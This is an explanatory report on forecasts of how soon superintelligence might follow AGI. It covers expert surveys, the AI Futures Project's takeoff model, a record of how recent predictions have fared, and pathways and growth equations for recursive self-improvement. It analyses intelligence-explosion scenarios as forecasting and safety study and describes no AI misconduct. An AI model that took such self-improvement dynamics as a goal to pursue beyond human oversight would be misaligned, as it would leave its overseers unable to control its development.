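None of these LEAP results forecasts the time between AGI and superintelligence. The oldest large body of evidence on that question comes from AI Impacts, a research group that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate how soon after that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions. In 2016 the median researcher gave this a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. In 2022 the median estimate for thirty years was 60%.

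These answers are the best survey evidence for a long gap. The researchers thought superintelligence might take another generation even after machines could do every task better than a worker, which is well past DeepMind's threshold for AGI. However, both surveys came before ChatGPT, and few of the respondents had reason to think hard about the question. In the same group's 2023 survey, a change of wording moved the median date by 69 years, which the AI Futures Project takes as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. A thirty-year gap from a similar survey therefore deserves only modest weight.

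Metaculus, a website that tracks the accuracy of volunteers' forecasts, has questions on how many months will separate the first AGI from the first superintelligence. It can't score those forecasts until a superintelligence exists, so participants don't get the feedback that makes forecasters good at predicting elections or inflation. Its dates for AGI are easier to use. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. That is about twenty years earlier than LEAP's median, though the aggregated questions define AGI in various ways, some much easier to meet.

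Researchers have occasionally asked small groups a related question. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that automated AI research would lead to rapid acceleration, given various hypothetical test results. A study this small is better for showing where people disagree than for establishing what experts in general believe.

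### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures model

The most detailed forecasts of the gap come from the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligence all arriving within months of one another in 2027. The group defined a superhuman coder as an AI that could do the work of a leading company's coding staff if the staff were 30 times larger and everyone on it were as good as the company's best coder but worked 30 times faster.

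The scenario led many readers to think its authors were sure of the year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists four newspapers and magazines that made this kind of error. The year 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. The median forecast, the year by which AGI was thought to have an even chance of existing, was later. When the scenario came out, it was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

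In December 2025 the group replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a new three-stage model. The first stage ends when AI does all of a company's coding, a milestone called the automated coder. In the second, AI acquires what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. That stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes the human staff unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself without them. It first becomes a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median colleague. It then equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the group's definition of AGI, and finally reaches ASI.

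AGI therefore comes late in this sequence, after AI has taken over AI research. By the group's definitions, most of the takeoff period may pass before AGI arrives. Only the last step, from top expert to ASI, is the gap in Altman's sense.

In some runs of the model, going from superhuman AI researcher to ASI takes months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available. The outcome depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. It improves slightly too slowly with the median settings, but fast enough in 38% of the simulations. The model gives a 43% chance of getting from automated coder to ASI in under three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, again to allow for automation outside software research.

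Kokotajlo expects a faster transition. With his April 2026 settings, the model goes from automated coder to ASI in one year, Lifland explained in a comment on the AI Futures Project's website. Changing only the rate at which AI's research taste improves, from Kokotajlo's estimate of 3.0 to Lifland's 2.1, lengthens this to a year and nine months. Lifland calls this rate by far the most important parameter for the length of takeoff, but nobody can measure it well yet. Both forecasters base their estimates on judgment and on how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability at other tasks.

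Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs a time horizon of about one year of human work, at 80% success, while Lifland thinks it needs 125 years. In the model, this difference moves the automated coder's arrival by only 14 months, because time horizons double every few months and the authors expect the doublings to speed up.

### How have these forecasts moved?

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI, meaning an AI that equals top experts, moved earlier by a similar amount, which puts Kokotajlo's at about mid-2029 instead of December 2030, and Lifland's at about mid-2033 instead of January 2035. The main reason was that AI agents had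 improved at coding faster than they expected.

The AI Futures Project published another update after the second quarter of 2026. Its forecast dates moved slightly earlier again, but very fast takeoffs became less likely because the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI before a better method has any effect. The project judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the original scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The project also said explicitly that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. LEAP's panelists could include such delays in their dates, which accounts for some of the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

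The update also introduced a simpler way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast and that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The result depends heavily on the current speedup. It is about 13 months if the speedup is fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, and almost four years if it is 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound.

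Two other methods, one based on time horizons and one on the revenue of AI companies, gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for a little more confidence. It is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be, since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views.

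Brendan Halstead, a third author, considered the model overconfident and cut its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Halstead also set a minimum gap of six months between the automated coder and AGI in a quarter of the simulations, because AI research may include sequential steps that the model misses. Three-quarters of the simulations have a maximum gap of two, five or ten years, because automated chip production could shorten the slowest cases.

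Kokotajlo and Lifland have repeatedly revised their forecasts, which is a reason to treat any single date with caution. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, 2027 from late 2022, the end of 2030 in January 2026 and mid-2029 three months later. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 before rising to 2035. Some of the changes came from new evidence, but the move to later dates during 2025 came mostly from fixing the model. The version behind *AI 2027* didn't properly account for software improvements getting harder to find, and had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would speed up research.

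Forecasts of how long the gap will last are less reliable than forecasts of when it will begin. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and wrote in December 2025 that the coming year would bring little evidence about takeoff either way. METR's tests can show whether coding ability is improving as fast as forecast, but no comparable test yet exists for how fast an AI research lab without humans would improve its own systems.

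### Two forecasts from November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

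Patel's two milestones are roughly two years or less apart and correspond closely to the AI Futures Project's milestones for a superhuman AI researcher and AGI. Patel's 2030 date is also close to Kokotajlo's mid-2029, although the two forecasters used very different methods. Neither of Patel's new dates is for superintelligence as DeepMind defines it.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. AI that capable before 2029 would meet Altman's looser tests for superintelligence almost as soon as people agreed that AGI existed. The 2040 median implies a much later and more gradual end to human work, so quoting it alone would leave out the 20% chance of a much faster change.

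### Do later dates for AGI mean a longer gap?

| Forecaster and date | Bar for AGI or nearest equivalent | Median date | Gap to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost | 2050, if before 2100 | Not stated |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | Not stated |
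| AI Impacts surveys | Unaided machines beat humans at every task | 2047 (2023 survey) | 50% within 30 years (2016 survey); 60% (2022 survey) |
| Metaculus and Manifold aggregate, December 2025 | Various | 2030 | Not stated |
| *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 (scenario, not a median) | Months |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 | Under 1 year (the model takes 1 year from automated coder to ASI) |
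| Lifland, December 2025 and April 2026 | Same | About mid-2033 | At least a 60% chance of under 3 years (60% from automated coder to ASI) |
| Patel, November 2026 | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not stated |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Not stated; 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |

The late dates in this table don't by themselves support a long gap between AGI and superintelligence, because a forecaster can move the AGI date by years without changing the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland did roughly this in April 2026, when both moved their dates for the automated coder and AGI about 18 months earlier. The time between those two milestones stayed at about one year for Kokotajlo and three years for Lifland.

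A forecast can also combine a later automated coder with a shorter gap to AGI, or an earlier one with a longer gap. In January 2026, Lifland forecast a later automated coder and a faster takeoff than the model's, which made his gap between automated coder and AGI about three years shorter. A forecaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's April update expected an automated coder earlier than Lifland did, but AGI later.

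An earlier AGI could mean either a faster or a slower takeoff. In the December 2025 model, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, because whatever makes AI good at speeding up research helps both before and after the automated coder. Self-improvement is at least as explosive as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He suspects a late AGI might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because the world would have built far more computing power by then, and the first AI able to do research would have all of it available.

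The panel's definition of AGI also suggests a short gap. AI research is mainly non-physical work, so by the time LEAP's AGI exists, AI will outperform all but the best AI researchers at 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at a price companies can afford. Any speedup from automated research will therefore be available when AGI arrives, and may have begun years earlier. A panelist could expect AGI in 2050 and superintelligence in 2051 without contradiction. Someone who defines AGI as AI that equals the median office worker, thinks it already exists, and expects superintelligence in 2035 has far earlier dates for both but expects a much longer gap.

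## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

Company leaders and outside experts have both gotten some forecasts wrong. The leaders' clearest error was about how fast the rest of the world would adopt AI. Outside experts have more often underestimated what AI would be able to do. Only a few forecasts can be checked so far, and nearly all of them concern coding, mathematics and AI research.

### Forecasts from the companies

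In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the forecast in February 2026, Amodei said it had come true at Anthropic, though not everywhere, and that people had read too much into it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, still calls the forecast clearly wrong, largely because Amodei overestimated how quickly programmers elsewhere would adopt the tools. Amodei was therefore closer on AI's ability than on its adoption, and only ability bears directly on how soon superintelligence follows AGI.

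An older forecast of Amodei's did better. Around 2023 he expected that within about three years, an AI would be hard to tell from a well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Patel considered this basically accurate but complained that the same AI couldn't take over large parts of office work. According to thezvi, the difference is easy to spot, but the forecast was right in spirit.

Sam Altman's June 2025 forecast that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026 has come true. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Altman's wording was loose enough that a much smaller discovery would have satisfied it.

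OpenAI also says it has met its most specific target. In October 2025, The Information reported Jakub Pachocki's prediction that AI would do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result.

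OpenAI's figures support a modest version of the claim. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. These numbers are consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, but most people would expect an intern to perform more consistently across tasks.

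The second goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, still stands, but OpenAI now describes it differently. Pachocki described a system that would work autonomously, while the September 2026 announcement describes one that "can work under human supervision". A supervised system could still do large projects by itself, but the newer description would be easier to meet.

Forecasts of AGI itself are only now coming due. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Elon Musk moved his latest date for AI smarter than any human from 2026 to 2027. Altman's forecast of an internal system that he would call AGI expires at the end of December, and he will decide whether it came true. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six public models, including the two strongest available, on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard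 for an employee. An AI that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis but falls short as a colleague could make Musk's forecast right or wrong, depending on what "smarter" means.

### Forecasts from outside

In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The record had already risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

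The best models have almost certainly passed 3.4 hours since then, though the available figures are extrapolations. As of August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed no model newer than Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reported that the exponential trend continued. At the rate given in that coverage, a doubling every four months, the May figure would reach about ten hours by early December. Ramez Naam's comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on scores on a general index of ability, implies almost nine hours for OpenAI's models.

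Naam's main argument is that such figures are a poor guide to real work. He estimates that on tasks researchers actually gave to AI, it succeeds 80% of the time when the task is about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that the people it times are new to the problem and so take longer than an experienced employee would. LEAP's experts were probably too cautious about METR's test, but this doesn't show that their forecasts of office automation are too cautious.

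Progress in mathematics surprised LEAP's experts more. They gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so this happened about fourteen years early.

The experts' 60% forecast did better than a 50% guess on the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy that squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and the forecast scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the guess. If the experts were wrong, it was about how soon the proof would come. A 60% chance over fifteen years works out to about 6% a year if the odds are the same each year, and the proof came in the panel's second year. One event at those odds could be luck, but Anthropic also proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic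 relative of the P versus NP problem, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

AI specialists have made similar errors. On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours. The record was then about five hours. By early March it was about twelve, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

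According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty range for overall progress is about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so Greenblatt's forecast may have been only slightly too low.

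Some outsiders have erred in the other direction. A reader in a discussion started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the *AI 2027* scenario's curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes in August 2025, and the record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. However, thezvi puts METR's estimate of a twofold research speedup several months ahead of the scenario. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all".

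| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic by his account; wrong overall |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI produces new scientific insights | 2026 | Correct |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, on OpenAI's definition and measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
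| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Not yet due |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4-hour tasks at 80% success | End of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May; almost certainly higher now |
| LEAP experts | 60% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | 2040 | Happened in November 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour tasks at 50% success | End of 2026 | About 12 hours by March; Cotra called the forecast too low |
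| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 4-hour tasks at 80% success | End of 2025 | Too fast; 1.5 hours in April 2026 |

### What company leaders know and what they gain

Company leaders see models months before anyone else does, and that advantage mattered in 2026. thezvi writes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The wider acceleration shows up only when the company's unreleased models are included. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published its own estimate of a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who believed that estimate would have been closer to METR's figure than Greenblatt was. In November, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes these changes as catching up on updates they should have made months before.

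Outsiders had some reason to be cautious. A company can raise money and hire more easily if it convinces people AGI is near, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in the same month as METR's report. Outsiders also can't fully check what the companies tell them. Anthropic let METR's researchers in for 11 weeks, then redacted the most important evidence because competitors could have used it, according to Mother Jones. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to come back.

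These incentives may not explain the forecasts. Amodei's 90% forecast brought bad publicity when it failed, and thezvi points out that a leader who wanted credit for foresight could have said two years and still looked clever if it took six months. OpenAI and Anthropic have also repeatedly forecast less revenue than they earned. thezvi suspects they do this on purpose to beat their own projections. If so, the companies exaggerate or understate as it suits them.

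Anthropic invests less than one might expect from a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a "country of geniuses in a data center" could be only a year or two away. Amodei explains that revenue has grown about tenfold a year, and that a company that builds for that growth can go bankrupt if it comes a year late. That is a sensible reason for caution even if he believes his forecast, but it also shows that he isn't certain enough of the date to risk bankruptcy on it.

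### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For years, OpenAI also had a contractual interest in when AGI arrived. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI agreed in 2019 to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. When Altman spoke of "a long continuation", AGI would still have ended Microsoft's access, so an early AGI that didn't change much would have suited OpenAI very well. But the contract defined AGI in financial terms, which limited what OpenAI could gain by merely announcing it.

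The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel did so, although payments would be spread over a longer period. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

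That arrangement lasted six months. Since April 27, 2026, OpenAI has owed Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and it has a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company, reach the same conclusion.

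Altman's August 2026 forecast of AGI by the end of the year and Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" in September both came after this change. Neither could have affected these payments or Microsoft's license, so the contract doesn't explain why the two men made these statements, though a wish to impress investors and customers might.

### Why outside forecasters may lag

Most of LEAP's panelists have no stake in a leading AI company, but they have to rely largely on what those companies publish. The superforecasters among them earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, not on questions like those about AGI.

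Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ten-level scale, and its superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. If forecasters already take all the evidence into account, their next revision should be as likely to go down as up, so a long run of upward revisions would suggest that they react too slowly. Two surveys are too few to establish this, but Cotra's "again" suggests the same habit.

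Many forecasters who specialize in AGI belong to a small community that worries mainly about AI causing a catastrophe, and its members have close ties to one another and to the AI companies. Mother Jones notes, for example, that Cotra, who now works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to become AGI forecasters, or to found or join an AI company. Agreement between forecasters and people at the companies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

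### Forecasts of the gap

No forecast of the gap between AGI and superintelligence has been tested, and none can be until people agree that AGI exists. The forecasts above mostly concerned progress while humans still ran the research, so accuracy on them is only a rough guide to who will be right about the gap.

Altman's forecasts, which imply a gap of up to two years, could be the first to be tested. If OpenAI has a system that he calls AGI by the end of 2026, and no early superintelligence exists by the end of 2028, the implied gap will have been too short. That outcome wouldn't contradict the thirty-year gap that AI researchers considered about as likely as not in 2016, because thirty years from 2026 is 2056.

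## How could AI get from AGI to superintelligence quickly?

Most arguments for a short gap start from the idea that an AI capable of AI research can help build a better AI, which then does the research even better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the classic version, which the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that this machine could design a better one and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

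Good's premises alone don't guarantee an explosion. Each machine might be only slightly better than the one before and take longer to design, in which case AI would keep improving without any explosion. Good also started with a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, which already meets Altman's tests for superintelligence. For the gap after AGI to be short, AI has to be able to design better AI earlier, when it is only about as good as people.

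In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, discussed self-improvement that keeps accelerating and, at least in the mathematics, reaches infinity at a finite date. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* modeled the speed of takeoff as the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, which he called recalcitrance. Takeoff speeds up if the effort grows faster than the difficulty. Researchers have since tried to estimate both.

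### How human-level systems add up

A company that trains an AGI can run a great many copies of it on the same computers, because training a model takes much more computing power than running one copy. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model of the time this way, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

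*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar estimate in a different way. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The estimate starts from the roughly ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the figure between 2 million and 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

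The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher will cost no more to run than today's models, but the first one might cost far more. Eth and Davidson point out that if it needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand experts. The huge workforce might therefore arrive some time after the first AGI, once better software brings the cost down.

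AI copies have advantages beyond their number. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, while a copy of an AI starts with everything the original has learned. Genewein and colleagues note that identical systems can also directly share the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, so what one copy learns on the job can improve all of them. People have to pass on their experience through speech and writing, which loses much of it. Unlike a human brain, a single copy can also think faster when given more computing power.

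These advantages make even DeepMind's demanding definition of superintelligence easier to meet than it looks. If the "tens of thousands" of experts that an ASI must outperform number 30,000, they do 300,000 years of work in ten years. Two million AI researchers, the low end of the estimate by Chan and colleagues, would do as much in about eight weeks.

Making each copy of an AI work faster is harder than running more copies. Ten years of research includes many steps that depend on earlier ones, and extra copies don't shorten that sequence. To finish it in one year, each copy has to work through the steps ten times as fast as a person. Working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 makes a copy about four times as fast, so it would also have to think about 2.4 times as fast as a person. That is a modest requirement when most of the time goes to thinking, but not when researchers have to wait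 for an experiment.

DeepMind's definition of AGI only requires a system to match the median human on most cognitive tasks, and a million people of average ability wouldn't make a great laboratory. The calculations above apply to an AI as good as a top researcher, which may come later than AGI by that definition.

### Four pathways to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI: scaling up, new algorithms, collectives of many AGIs, and recursive self-improvement. AI can advance along all of them at once, and progress on one helps the others.

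Scaling means training and running AI with more computing power, bigger models and more data. It is the only pathway with a long enough record to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. They round down from 11.25, the product of three yearly increases: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each computation. At tenfold a year, effective compute grows 100 times in two years and about 15 times in 14 months, the shortest gap in Altman's 2026 forecasts.

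This growth doesn't require AI to do research, since the three rates come largely from a period when people did nearly all of it. The rates are uncertain. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as sixfold a year, which would double the total. If spending stopped growing, the other two rates would still multiply to 4.5, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. At that pace, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Over a long gap between AGI and superintelligence, an AGI that only a government could afford at first might become affordable for a mid-sized company.

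It is less clear how much the extra computing power would increase intelligence. Even in chess, a program that searches more positions by brute force does badly, and the big gains have come from choosing better which positions to search. But Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence, even if none were cleverer than a person. They see the main question for this pathway as whether companies can keep scaling for long enough.

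New algorithms are much harder to forecast. Genewein and colleagues separate gradual developments of today's methods, such as better memory and continual learning, from breaks with those methods, such as an entirely new way to design or train AI. Some of the gradual developments are necessary for AGI, so that work will be done before the gap begins. A break could suddenly shorten the gap, but one may never happen.

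A collective of AGIs could be superintelligent, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. AI collectives might also be easier to run than human ones. The AGI head of a large company could talk to every employee directly, which would remove layers of management. Alternatively, AGIs could trade with one another and use prices to divide up the work. Human groups benefit both from dividing up work and from having members who know different things. Copies of one model automatically get the benefit of dividing up work, but it is unclear how much they can benefit from differences in knowledge. Developers could, however, train some copies as specialists and then reproduce those in large numbers.

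Recursive self-improvement, the modern form of Good's argument, can work in at least three ways. AI can improve the designs of its successors, including their code and chips. It can also produce knowledge and data for them to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same. Finally, AI systems can specialize, which frees resources for more AI and further specialization. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human society, noting that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

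Of the four pathways, collectives could have the earliest effect, because a company could run many copies of its first AGI as soon as it had one. Scaling is the most predictable, but growth of tenfold a year implies a gap of years unless AGI is already close to superintelligence. A gap of months depends mainly on self-improvement, the pathway with no historical precedent.

### A model of the feedback

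Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback with a simple example. One AGI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AGIs. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many more papers each later doubling needs. If each needs three times as many as the last (six, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as many (three, then 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If that pattern continued forever, progress would become infinite after eight months. At the dividing line, each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, but there are also twice as many AGIs to write them, so every doubling takes two months.

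The mathematical version adapts a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *A* stands for the level of software and *R* for research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. Ord explains that economists usually assume λ is 1 or less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves.

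While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *R*, and absorbing the constant of proportion into *c*, gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, stays exponential when it equals 1, and slows when it is below 1.

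### How long would the doublings take?

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. If *r* is 2, λ is 1 and the multiplier is about 0.71, so the second doubling takes 4.2 months and the third takes 3 months. The table extends this to ten doublings and, for comparison, to 33.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling alone | Ten doublings | 33 doublings |
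|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 8 days | 20 months | Under 21 months |
| 1.2 | 93% | 3 months | 45 months | Nearly 7 years |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months | 16.5 years |
| 0.8 | 107% | 11 months | 84 months | About 62 years |

Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as efficient. A company could then run about a thousand times as many copies of the same AI on the same computers, or use the gain to build a more capable one. The model doesn't estimate how much smarter the result would be, so ten doublings are not a definition of superintelligence.

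The distance from AGI to superintelligence can be measured in years of ordinary progress. At Genewein and colleagues' rate, effective compute grows about a thousandfold in three years, so ten doublings of software match roughly three years of recent growth from all sources, and thirty-three match ten years. If three more years of ordinary progress would turn AGI into superintelligence, the fourth column applies, and *r* changes the answer by a factor of about four. If it would take ten years' worth, the last column applies, and *r* makes the difference between less than two years and most of a lifetime. The value of *r* therefore matters more the further apart AGI and superintelligence are.

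The length of the first doubling can matter just as much. Eth and Davidson estimated that human researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI software about every six months. They guessed that an AI workforce might initially cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month instead of six, every time in the table shrinks to a sixth. Ten doublings then take 14 months at an *r* of 0.8, compared with 20 months at an *r* of 2 when the first doubling takes six months. The gap can therefore be short even if *r* is below 1, which rules out a runaway explosion.

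### How large is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an *r* of about 4, an estimate Eth and Davidson treat with great caution.

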